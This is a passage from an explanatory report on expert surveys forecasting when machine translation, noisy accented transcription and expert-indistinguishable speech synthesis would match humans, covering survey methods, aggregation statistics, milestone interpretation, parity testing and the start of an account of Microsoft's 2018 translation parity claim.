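# Researchers' forecasts for machine translation, transcription and speech synthesis, and when they came true

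## What did AI researchers predict about translation and speech?

Machine translation uses software to turn text in one language into text in another. Speech recognition, or automatic transcription, turns speech into text, and speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, turns text into speech. Engineers have worked on all three for more than half a century, and for most of that time the machines were plainly worse than people.

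In 2016 AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, asked several hundred AI researchers when machines would be able to do dozens of tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The group called these tasks milestones and asked again in 2022 and 2023. Three of the milestones concern language: translating as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation, transcribing accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person, and reading a text aloud so well that an expert can't tell the recording from a voice actor's.

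The forecasts for translation, transcription and speech synthesis are an unusually good test of expert forecasting because each one specifies a task and a kind of person to compare the machine with, and the dates are close. Many other predictions about AI are too vague or too far off to check. In 2016, researchers gave each of the three milestones even odds of being reached by a date between 2023 and 2026, and that period is now nearly over.

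To judge the forecasts, we need to know what the researchers were predicting and which number counts as their prediction. The 2016 answers yield two different sets of dates, depending on how one combines them, and the two dates for transcription are about two years apart.

### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey in May and June 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted (21%) replied.

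The questionnaire had 32 milestones, and to keep it short the team gave each person only four, drawn at random. As a result, only 42 people gave forecasts for translation, 33 for transcription and 43 for reading aloud. The team then split respondents between two forms of the question, so each published median is based on roughly 20 answers, or perhaps 16 or 17 for transcription. With so few answers, a median can move by years if two or three people change their minds.

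The team also chose these people without regard to their knowledge of language, so a computer vision researcher was as likely to get the translation question as someone who had built a translation system. The results show what machine-learning researchers in general expected, rather than what specialists in translation or speech expected.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the two later rounds. In the summer of 2022, the team contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the previous year, and 738 (17%) replied. In October 2023, they expanded the survey to six publication venues and offered each respondent $50. They received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those with a working email address, and around 250 estimates for each milestone. Judging by sample size alone, the 2023 estimates are far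 more trustworthy than the 2016 ones.

When response rates are low, the people who answer may not be representative. In 2016 respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for people who didn't respond, and they had fewer citations. In 2023 researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average recipient, and people working in industry were also underrepresented. It's hard to say whether these differences biased the forecasts for transcription, or in which direction.

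The effect of surveying researchers from more venues in 2023 is easier to check, because Grace and colleagues compare respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who hadn't. The two groups' forecast dates differ by less than a month for transcription and reading aloud, and by half a year for translation. The added venues therefore explain little of any change in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

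### The wording

The questions appear in full in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

For translation, the machine must produce work "about as good as" that of someone who speaks both languages fluently but is "unskilled at translation", rather than that of a professional translator. It must do this "for most types of text" and "for most popular languages", including some "known to be difficult, like Czech, Chinese and Arabic".

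The transcription task requires a machine to "transcribe human speech with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" and to do so "as well as a typical human can".

For reading aloud, the machine gets "a written passage" and must produce a recording that "an expert listener" can't tell from one by "a voice actor".

Whether a machine has succeeded depends heavily on words like "most", "typical" and "expert" in these sentences. Respondents predicted later dates for two other translation tasks on the list, which involved languages new to the machine.

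Respondents were predicting when a task would become feasible, which the questionnaire defines as the point at which "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. They had to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so they were not predicting when somebody would first build a system that does the task, or when a product would go on sale.

This test gives forecasters who named early dates some benefit of the doubt, because a milestone can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it. For example, if in 2021 a rich lab could have built a perfect synthetic narrator in ten months, but no lab tried until 2024, the milestone was feasible by 2021. The lack of a public demonstration therefore doesn't quite prove that a milestone was infeasible, although a demonstration can prove that it was feasible.

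The wording of the translation, transcription and reading-aloud tasks did not change across the three surveys. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention minor edits to some task descriptions between 2016 and 2022 to keep them accurate, but the descriptions of these tasks are identical in 2016 and 2023. The team also kept every old task on the list, including any that machines had arguably already mastered. Respondents in 2022 or 2023 could therefore have been predicting a future date for something machines could already do.

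### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts put the timing question in two forms, and each respondent saw only one of them.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent supplies dates. How many years until the task has a small chance (10%) of being feasible? An even chance (50%)? A high chance (90%)? In the fixed-years framing, the respondent supplies probabilities. How likely is it that the task will be feasible within 10 years? Within 20? Within 50? (The 2017 paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.)

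Either way, the person ends up naming three points on a curve that shows the chance of success rising over time. A perfectly consistent forecaster would draw the same curve under both framings. Real forecasters don't. Here are the median answers from 2016:

| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
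| Translation | 3 | 7 | 15 | 50% | 65% | 94.5% |
| Transcription | 5 | 10 | 20 | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| Reading aloud | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The three columns of years come from one half of the respondents, and the three columns of percentages from the other half.

People who give probabilities are usually more cautious than people who give dates. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about machines that beat humans at every task, those who gave dates predicted a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities predicted a 50% chance within 34 years.

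The half of the researchers who gave dates also expected translation sooner than the half who gave probabilities. The first half gave it a 50% chance within seven years, and the second gave it the same chance within ten. The gap was wider at longer horizons, where the first half thought translation 90% likely within 15 years and the second thought it only 65% likely within 20. The first half's answers make translation look like the easiest of the three tasks, while the second half's make it look like the hardest.

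For reading aloud, both halves of the respondents put the even-odds date ten years away. For transcription, those asked for a date also said ten years, but those asked for a probability gave a 65% chance by then, so they must have reached 50% sooner. This reverses the usual pattern, since the supposedly more cautious framing produced the earlier forecast. With so few people in each half, the difference may be due to chance, but it matters for the published date.

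### From three points to one date

The team found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they used both. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the result the aggregate forecast, which takes three steps to produce.

The first step is to turn each person's three points into a smooth curve. The team used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero, climb, and level off towards 100%. Two numbers fix the curve: a shape $k$, which governs how it bends, and a scale $\theta$, which stretches it along the time axis. The chance that the task is feasible within $t$ years is

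$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t s^{k-1} e^{-s/\theta}\, ds$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is just the constant that makes the curve top out at 100%. Two numbers can't usually hit three points exactly, so the fit is by least squares: if the respondent gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, choose the $k$ and $\theta$ that make $\sum_i (F(t_i) - p_i)^2$ as small as possible.

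The second step is to average the curves. For each future year, take every respondent's probability and compute the mean:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j(t)$$

The third step is to find where the average curve crosses 50%. That year is the 50% date.

For example, suppose two respondents, one from each half of the 2016 survey, gave the median answers on translation.

The first forecast is 10% at 3 years, 50% at 7 and 90% at 15. The best-fitting gamma curve, with $k \approx 2.84$ and $\theta \approx 2.83$, fits well, giving about 11%, 49% and 91% at those times.

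The second gives 50% within 10 years, 65% within 20 and 94.5% within 50. These answers are hard to fit because the probability rises quickly at first and then slowly. The best curve ($k \approx 0.72$, $\theta \approx 25.5$) gives 48%, 68% and 92%.

At year eight, the first curve has reached about 57% and the second about 42%, for an average of about 50%. This two-person panel's 50% date is therefore eight years from mid-2016, or 2024.

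The actual aggregate from all 42 respondents is also 8 years. This match is limited evidence, because two typical respondents can't stand in for all 42, but it shows how forecasts of 7 years from one half and 10 from the other can produce an aggregate of 8.

Averaging probabilities instead of dates has a big practical advantage because it can handle respondents who answer "never". The team recorded these answers in the 2023 data as 100,000,000 years, and a single one would make an average of dates uselessly large. In an average of probability curves, the same respondent contributes a probability close to zero in every relevant year. The exact size of the stand-in number had little effect on the result.

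A weakness of the method is that a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a person who thinks there is a real chance that the task will never be feasible. This is a serious objection for human-level AI, but it matters much less for transcribing speech in a noisy room, which hardly anybody doubts is possible.

### Why transcription has two dates

For translation, the plain median is 7 years and the aggregate is 8. For reading aloud, the median is 10 years and the aggregate is 9. The gap is wider for transcription, where the median is 10 years and the aggregate is 7.8.

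Part of the 2.2-year gap arises because the ten-year median uses only the people who gave dates, while the aggregate also includes the people who gave probabilities, who were more optimistic about transcription. If we repeat the two-person exercise with the median answers on transcription, the average curve crosses 50% at about nine years, so including the people who gave probabilities accounts for about one year of the gap.

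The remaining year or so must come from how the individual answers are spread around the median. People like round numbers, so suppose that seven of 16 people say five years and nine say ten. The median is ten, the same as it would be without the seven optimists. But if each person's curve is about as wide as the typical one, the average of the 16 curves crosses 50% at around seven and a half years, because the optimists' curves are already high by then.

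We can only guess whether the real answers on transcription looked like this. The answers on reading aloud offer some support, because both halves of the sample put even odds at ten years and the aggregate still came out at nine. Differences between the framings can't explain that gap, so most of it must come from the spread of individual answers.

The aggregate date is probably the better summary of what researchers thought, since it uses everybody's answers and all three points from each person. The plain median is easier to understand, and people tend to quote it. For transcription, the forecast falls in early 2024 or in 2026, depending on which of the two is used.

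### The dates, survey by survey

The table gives the 50% dates. The aggregates combine both framings, but the medians come only from the fixed-probabilities framing, so aggregates and medians aren't directly comparable.

| Milestone | 2016 aggregate | 2023 aggregate | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 (8 years) | 2028 or earlier | 2023 (7 years) | 2027 |
| Transcription | 2024 (7.8 years) | 2028 or earlier | 2026 (10 years) | 2027 |
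| Reading aloud | 2025 (9 years) | 2028 or earlier | 2026 (10 years) | 2027 |

A 50% date is the middle of a wide range. The typical respondent who gave dates in 2016 thought machine translation had a 10% chance of reaching the standard by 2019 and a 90% chance by 2031. The 10% and 90% dates were 2021 and 2036 for transcription, and 2021 and 2031 for reading aloud.

Between the first two AI Impacts rounds, a partly different team asked about the same three milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, mostly in autumn 2019, and used 296 responses for its forecasts. It asked when somebody would have achieved each milestone and made it public, which is easier to verify and harder to satisfy than the AI Impacts test of when the milestone would be feasible. It also tightened the translation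 question slightly, from "about as good as" an untrained bilingual to "as well as" one.

Nineteen of their respondents gave dates for translation. The medians were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%. This puts even odds in 2024, one year later than the 2016 median, and the stricter test could easily account for the difference. Individual answers varied widely. At least one machine-learning researcher gave zero years even for the 90% chance, and so believed that machines had probably met the standard already, while another gave 20 years for a 50% chance.

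*Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay by Scott Alexander, compares the first two AI Impacts surveys and gives the 2022 median forecast for all three milestones as 2027. That is only one year later than the 2016 medians for transcription and reading aloud, but four years later for translation.

Researchers may have been disappointed by six years of progress in machine translation, but they also seem to have written "five years" when a task sounded hard but doable. Of the 32 milestones on the 2022 list, 16 have a median of 2027. These include assembling any LEGO set, folding laundry, doing well at the Putnam mathematics competition, and playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which Alexander counts as done in 2019. In 2016 the stock answer was ten years, the median for 15 of the 32 tasks, including transcription and reading aloud.

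Alexander explains this by arguing that most respondents had never thought about most of the tasks, so they guessed a number of years that sounded reasonable. That number, he says, depends on how hard a task feels and hardly at all on the current year, so people who answer this way will keep pushing the date back as time passes. Across the whole list, he found that the typical forecast moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. That is halfway between no change, which would mean respondents had kept to the same date, and six years, which would mean they had kept to the same distance from the present.

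The median forecasts for translation fit Alexander's account fairly well. They put it seven years away in 2016, five in 2019 and five again in 2022. Three years of progress between the last two surveys brought it no closer, although the change of wording makes them harder to compare. If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecast is more informative than the later two because seven years wasn't the stock answer. Respondents seem to have had some particular reason to expect translation sooner than most of the list.

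For 2023, Grace and colleagues plot the aggregate dates on a chart without printing the numbers. The chart ranks the tasks by date, and all three language milestones come before building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model. Grace and colleagues say those two tasks had at least even odds by 2028, so the dates for the language milestones can't be later than that.

All three dates also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. Among respondents who gave dates, the average wait until a 50% chance of AI managing the task, excluding extreme answers, fell by 2.7 years for translation, 2.7 for transcription and 1.9 for reading aloud. The predicted dates moved by less than this because the surveys were more than a year apart. Only the drop for transcription is statistically significant. For translation, the true change in the wait could be anything from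 an increase of two years to a decrease of more than seven.

The forecast order of the three also changed. In the 2016 aggregate, transcription came first, closely followed by translation, and reading aloud came last. By 2023, reading aloud was first and translation was last.

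## What would count as meeting each milestone?

Before looking at test results, we should go through the three descriptions phrase by phrase and work out what a machine would have to do to meet each one.

### Translation

"About as good as" is easier to meet than "as good as", since a machine that makes slightly more mistakes than the person still passes. Grace and colleagues seem to read it this way, because their 2023 short label for the task is translating "nearly as well as" an untrained bilingual. But nobody specified how much worse the machine may be.

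"Unskilled at translation" makes the milestone much easier still to meet. Lots of people speak two languages fluently but translate clumsily, keeping the original word order or rendering idioms word for word. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* sets a higher standard for some other milestones, such as "a team of human experts" for translating a newly discovered language, so the low standard here looks deliberate.

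Researchers have rarely compared machines with the person this milestone describes, who is fluent in both languages but isn't a professional translator. Hassan, Aue and colleagues compared Microsoft's system with professionals in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). They also report that it beat crowd-sourced translations by non-professionals, but they warn that many crowd workers seem to have "only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages". Yan, Yan and colleagues hired junior, medium and senior translators for *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), but even the juniors were working translators. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) also used professionals, who translated 100 texts that the researchers had designed to be hard for Google's Gemini 2.5.

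Untrained bilinguals are easy to find, but it's hard to stop them from using machine translation. *Milimili. Collecting Parallel Data via Crowdsourcing* (2023) reports that people paid two cents per translation used it whenever it covered the language pair. Professionals use it too. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) reports that translators now rely so heavily on such tools that the researchers had to ban the tools to get a fair comparison.

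Training also does not help equally with every aspect of translation. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators and experts in natural language processing corrected machine translations of specialised texts. The translators kept closer to the original meaning but made more terminology errors. A bilingual engineer may well translate a manual better than a professional translator who has never seen the equipment.

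"Most types of text" is a stricter requirement than most tests have set, because researchers have tested news far more than anything else. Hassan and colleagues used only news and don't claim that their result applies to other kinds of text. Yan and colleagues added technology and biomedicine, but they took those sentences from news texts too. A machine that meets the milestone should also translate contracts, recipes and text messages well. It doesn't have to handle every type of text, so it can translate poetry very badly and still meet the milestone.

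The phrase "most popular languages" also makes the milestone harder to meet. Ten languages can be translated in 90 directions, and nearly all published tests translate into or out of English. The survey names Czech, which has only about ten million native speakers, so "popular" can't just mean the few largest languages. People dispute whether it includes languages with little data.

The description doesn't specify who should judge the translations, and the choice can reverse the result. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) compared the judgments of two translators and one fluent non-translator on the same German-to-English translations. The non-translator preferred the machine's version 66% of the time and a professional's 19%. Both translators preferred the professional's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%. One non-translator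 may have unusual preferences, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) also found that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did, and agreed with each other more often.

Professionals are therefore the better judges. Using them wouldn't be unfair to the machine, because a strict judge would mark down the untrained bilingual too.

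### Transcription

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. *Beyond WER* (2026) points out that researchers mostly report one average across all speakers. An average can hide terrible results for a minority of them.

The milestone requires "a variety of accents", so that average alone isn't enough to judge whether it has been met. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) reports that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had an error rate of 3.64% on a standard set of recordings and higher rates on two sets of Scottish speakers. Differences in transcription style may explain part of the gap, and Whisper may have been trained on the standard set.

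The machine only has to do as well as a typical person, so it can be better with some accents than others. A typical Texan also struggles with an Aberdeen accent. Poor results on Scottish speech count against the machine only if ordinary listeners do better on the same recordings.

"In a noisy environment" doesn't specify the volume or kind of noise, and both affect the result. With a little noise the task is easy, and with enough noise neither people nor machines can make out a word, so they tie at zero. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* cites a test in which Whisper beat native listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in pub noise. The survey also puts accents and noise in the same sentence, so passing a separate test for each isn't quite enough, and a proper test needs accented speakers in noisy places.

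The survey's phrase "a typical human" presumably means an ordinary person who knows the language and hears normally. This is a lower standard than the paid transcribers speech researchers often compare their systems with, who have practice and can replay the recording. The survey doesn't specify how many times the typical human may listen.

It also leaves open what counts as a mistake. *Beyond WER* cites a finding that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words, such as "um" and false starts. But most people leave out the ums when they write down a conversation. Unless researchers score the person and the machine by the same rules, they may mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy.

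### Reading aloud

The description of this milestone doesn't mention languages or accents, so one language is enough. The machine can also use any voice, since it doesn't have to imitate a particular actor.

Other parts of the description are demanding. "A written passage" is longer than the single sentences that researchers often use in listening tests. In a passage, the reader has to stress the right words based on what came before, and a listener has time to notice if the pitch falls the same way in every sentence. "A voice actor" is a trained performer, so a machine that sounds just like an untrained person reading aloud could still fail.

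"An expert listener" is the hardest condition. The survey doesn't specify the field of expertise, but an audio engineer, a phonetician or a casting director would all notice things that most people miss. Published tests mostly use lay listeners. I take "listener" to exclude detection software.

In many speech synthesis tests, listeners rate each recording for naturalness, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). A synthetic voice and a human one can get equal scores even if listeners can tell them apart. For example, a listener could give both a 4 because the machine sounds a bit flat and the actor overdoes it.

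### When the test uses the wrong people

Tests with the wrong comparator are still useful, but often only a pass or only a failure is informative. A machine that matches a professional translator should also match an untrained bilingual on the same texts, but one that loses to the professional may or may not match the bilingual. For reading aloud, a failure is the informative result. Experts are harder to fool than the public, so a machine that can't fool the public shouldn't be able to fool an expert either.

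| Milestone | People in the survey's wording | People in most tests | If the machine passes | If the machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Untrained bilingual | Professional translators | Probably good enough | Undecided |
| Transcription | Typical person | Paid transcribers | Probably good enough | Undecided |
| Reading aloud | Expert listener | Lay listeners | Undecided | Not good enough |

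The table includes the word "probably" because professionals sometimes do bad work. Hassan and colleagues found that supposedly professional reference translations were sometimes of "remarkably poor quality", partly because translation agencies had passed the job on to crowd workers.

### Why a tie doesn't prove equality

Researchers say a machine has reached human parity when its output scores no worse than the work of the people they compare it with. Hassan and colleagues declare parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the machine's scores and the people's, and Toral uses the same definition.

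This definition makes parity easier to reach with a bad experiment. A difference is statistically significant when it's too large to put down to chance, and in a small experiment chance can explain quite large differences. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science is reporting that there was no difference after only failing to find strong evidence of one.

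*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) demonstrated the problem on Microsoft's system. When people rated sentences in context, about 900 translated by humans and 900 by the machine, the human translations averaged 80.3 out of 100 and the machine's 76.5, a significant difference. When people instead rated whole documents, about 110 of each kind, the averages were 78.9 and 76.0, and the gap of about three points was no longer significant. Under the usual definition, the machine would have reached parity simply because the sample was smaller.

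The remedy is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then test whether the data rule it out. Let $d$ be the human's score minus the machine's, and let $\Delta$ be the largest shortfall we're willing to ignore. A non-inferiority test checks whether the machine is worse by less than $\Delta$. At the usual 5% level, it passes if

$$\hat{d} + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} < \Delta$$

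where $\hat{d}$ is the measured difference and SE is its standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. An equivalence test also requires that the machine isn't better by $\Delta$ or more:

$$\hat{d} - 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} > -\Delta$$

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls this pair of checks the two one-sided tests procedure. Both checks pass only when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. A small, noisy experiment fails because its interval is wide, so nobody can pass by collecting less data.

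Non-inferiority is the right test for translation and transcription, since a machine that beats the person has obviously met the milestone. It also suits the phrase "about as good as", with $\Delta$ standing for "about". But somebody has to choose $\Delta$, and the survey contains no guidance on how to do so.

We can apply this to results from Läubli and colleagues, who asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's system and a human translator on accuracy. On isolated sentences, they preferred the human in 86 of 189 choices, excluding ties (45.5%, with a 90% interval of about 39.5% to 51.5%). If we count a preference for the human of up to 55% as close enough, the machine passes a non-inferiority test. It fails an equivalence test because the translators may have preferred the machine by more than the same margin.

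When raters compared whole documents, they preferred the human translation in 104 of 178 choices, or 58.4%, with an interval from about 52.4% to 64.5%. The machine fails both tests here. A larger sample of isolated sentences wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because some errors show up only in context.

### How many trials a voice test needs

The test for reading aloud is cleaner. An expert hears two recordings of the same passage, one by a voice actor and one by a machine, and says which is the actor's. If the expert can't tell them apart, their guesses will be right 50% of the time.

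The 95% margin of error around a result near 50%, after $n$ independent trials, is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With 100 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so an expert who gets exactly 50 right might have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. A score of 59 isn't significantly better than chance, so a careless researcher could report that the expert couldn't tell the voices apart, even though the expert's true success rate might be as high as 68%.

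Getting the margin down to 5 points takes about 385 trials. That is still rather few for a formal equivalence test with limits of 45% and 55%, because the measured rate would have to fall within about 0.8 points of 50% to pass. A perfect synthetic voice would pass only about a quarter of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take around 860 trials.

Those figures assume that the trials are independent, which they usually aren't. Some listeners have better ears than others, and some synthetic voices have a recurring flaw that gives them away. If each listener does $m$ trials and the correlation between one listener's answers is $\rho$, the effective number of trials is smaller by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose ten listeners do 40 trials each, with a correlation of just 0.05. Their 400 trials are only as precise as about 136 independent ones, and the margin is more than 8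 points. Reusing the same few voices widens it further.

Translation tests can also rely on a small sample of sentences. Graham and colleagues found that, in the data behind Microsoft's claim of human parity, 828 ratings of one system on text originally written in Chinese covered only 92 different sentences.

A group's average can also hide one expert who does much better than the rest. If nine experts guess and a tenth is right 90% of the time, the group scores 54%, which is inside the 5-point limit. Whether the machine has met the milestone then depends on whether "an expert listener" means a typical expert or any expert. A typical expert seems the more natural reading, but researchers should report each listener's score so that readers can check.

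### What the feasibility clause does to the dates

Because the survey allows a top lab almost a year to do the task, a public demonstration implies that the task was feasible up to a year earlier. If a top lab gives the first demonstration in June 2025, the task was already feasible in July 2024, so a forecast of 2024 can be right.

"Up to" is needed because the lab may have been lucky. If the system depended on a discovery that somebody happened to make in March 2025, it's debatable whether the lab "could" have built it the previous summer.

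A milestone is met when a capable system exists, even if nobody tests it properly until much later. If researchers show in 2026 that a system from 2024 fools expert listeners, the milestone was met in 2024. This rule doesn't apply to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which didn't ask about feasibility.

### Two dates for each milestone

Each milestone needs two dates because the descriptions have so many conditions. The narrow-test date is when a machine first matched people on a restricted version of the task, such as translating news between one pair of languages. The full-wording date is when the evidence first covers every condition in the survey's description. Under the feasibility clause, either date can be up to a year earlier.

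Judging a milestone by a narrow test rather than by its full wording can change whether a forecast looks too cautious or too bold. If a machine passed a narrow test in 2019, but evidence that one met the full wording came only in 2027, a forecast of 2024 would be about five years too late by the first date and three years too early by the second.

The best argument for the narrow-test date is that a particular experiment fixes it, so critics can't keep postponing it by thinking of another accent or kind of document. Success on one version of a task can also be a sign that the rest will follow quickly, if the same method works wherever there is enough data. Respondents, who had only a few minutes for the whole survey, may also have been picturing a standard benchmark.

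The researchers were asked about "most types of text", a "noisy environment" and an "expert listener". Dating each milestone from the first narrow test in which a machine matched people ignores those conditions. That date is also likely to be too early. If 20 teams run small tests of machines that are slightly worse than people, a few will probably find no significant difference by chance, and the first of those results will set the date.

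The full-wording date matches the question as written, but it depends on what researchers choose to test. Few people want to fund a study of untrained bilinguals once machines are competing with professionals, so a machine could meet the milestone years before anybody proves it. Taken too literally, the full wording might never be satisfied, because there will always be another language or a noisier setting left to test.

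On balance, the full-wording date is fairer for resolving a forecast, if we read the wording sensibly. "Most" should mean more than half, evidence from several studies should count together, and a win against professionals should count as a win against amateurs. Even then, it's better to treat this date as the latest plausible one, because the milestone may have become feasible some time earlier.

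## When did machine translation first rival human translators, and why was that disputed?

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system for translating Chinese news into English had reached human parity. Later that year a system from Charles University in Prague beat a professional agency at translating English news into Czech. Other researchers re-tested Microsoft's translations within months, and the Prague team re-tested its own. The date when machine translation first rivaled humans on a narrow test depends on how much of the two results these re-tests confirmed.

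Both systems used neural machine translation, which was just starting to replace an older method when AI Impacts ran its first survey.

### How neural translation works

A good Czech translation of "She loaded the magazine" is "Nabila zásobník". Czech drops the pronoun, and the verb's final -a shows that the subject is a woman. Czech also has separate words for a magazine that holds bullets (*zásobník*) and one that holds articles (*časopis*).

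*A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) explains that older, phrase-based systems cut a sentence into words and short phrases and translated them largely independently. Such a system could easily pick *časopis* here. A neural system uses the whole sentence at every step.

The system starts by splitting the text into subwords. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted a data compression technique called byte pair encoding to do this. The method starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces, so the system can build words that weren't in the training text. "Loaded" might become "load" and "ed", and "Nabila"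 might become "Nabil" and "a".

An encoder then turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 in Microsoft's system), and adjusts each vector to reflect the rest of the sentence. In 2016 most systems did this with a recurrent network, which reads one word after another. The Transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention to process all the pieces at once.

Attention works by computing three vectors for each piece: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a piece's query with every piece's key, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming machine translation*, give the formula:

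$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a query. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total.

For example, treat each English word as one piece, and suppose the scores for "magazine" are 0 for "She", 2 for "loaded", 0 for "the" and 1 for "magazine" itself. The exponentials are 1, 7.39, 1 and 2.72, so the weights are about 8%, 61%, 8% and 22%. The new vector for "magazine" consists mostly of information from "loaded", which suggests a magazine of bullets. The network learns to set these weights during training. Popel and colleagues found a strong link of this kind in their own system between "magazine" and "gun" in a longer sentence, and another between "her" and "woman". A Transformer makes many such comparisons in parallel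 and repeats them over several layers.

A decoder writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step it uses attention to consult the encoded English, and it gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here the decoder might output "Nabil" first. The link back to "She" makes "a" the likely next piece, because "Nabil" alone would make the subject a man. Then come "zásob" and "ník". An early mistake can cause errors in everything after it, so most systems keep several partial translations and choose between them at the end. This method is called beam search, and the Prague system used it with four partial translations at a time.

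The network learns all this from pairs of sentences that people have translated, by adjusting its numbers to make the human translation more probable. Translated pairs are scarce, but text in a single language is plentiful, and back-translation makes use of it. For example, a Czech-to-English system translates "Nabila zásobník" from a Czech newspaper, and the English-to-Czech system is trained on the resulting pair. A mistranslation such as "She charged the container" does little harm, because the network is learning to write the Czech side, which a Czech person wrote.

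Popel and colleagues used about 65 million Czech news sentences in this way because less than 1% of their human-translated sentence pairs came from news and 63% came from film subtitles.

### What machines could do in 2016

By the time of the 2016 survey, neural systems were already winning academic competitions. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) describes the systems Edinburgh entered in that year's WMT, the field's annual conference and competition. They translated in both directions between English and each of four languages: Czech, German, Romanian and Russian. In seven of the eight directions, human judges ranked Edinburgh's system first or tied for first among those trained only on the permitted data.

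The public was still using phrase-based translation. Google Translate covered 103 languages and translated over 140 billion words a day (Schuster, Johnson and Thorat, 2016, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*). A respondent who judged the state of the art by Google Translate would have based that judgment on a method that was being replaced.

Google began switching to neural translation in September, starting with Chinese to English, which accounted for about 18 million translations a day. In November it extended the neural system to eight languages paired with English, covering more than 35% of all queries. Google's *Found in translation* describes this as a bigger improvement than those of the previous ten years combined. Speed had been an obstacle as well as quality, but that autumn Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) showed in *Is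 Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* that neural systems could run fast enough for commercial use.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) asked people fluent in both languages to rate English-to-French translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The best phrase-based system averaged 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and human translators 4.82. The neural system had closed about 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. Le and Schuster write that it still dropped words, got names and rare terms wrong, and translated each sentence without regard to the ones around it.

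### Microsoft's claim

Eighteen months later, Hassan and colleagues combined nine Transformer systems and picked the best of their candidate translations. Some systems wrote a draft and then revised it. The team trained others to agree with a system that wrote sentences from right to left, which helps limit the damage from early mistakes.

The test sentences came from a set of 2,001 that WMT had used in 2017. Fifteen bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one translation at a time, in random order. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Each source of translations received at least 1,827 ratings. The machine averaged 69.0, the professional translators 68.5, and Google Translate, as it stood in October 2017, 54.1.

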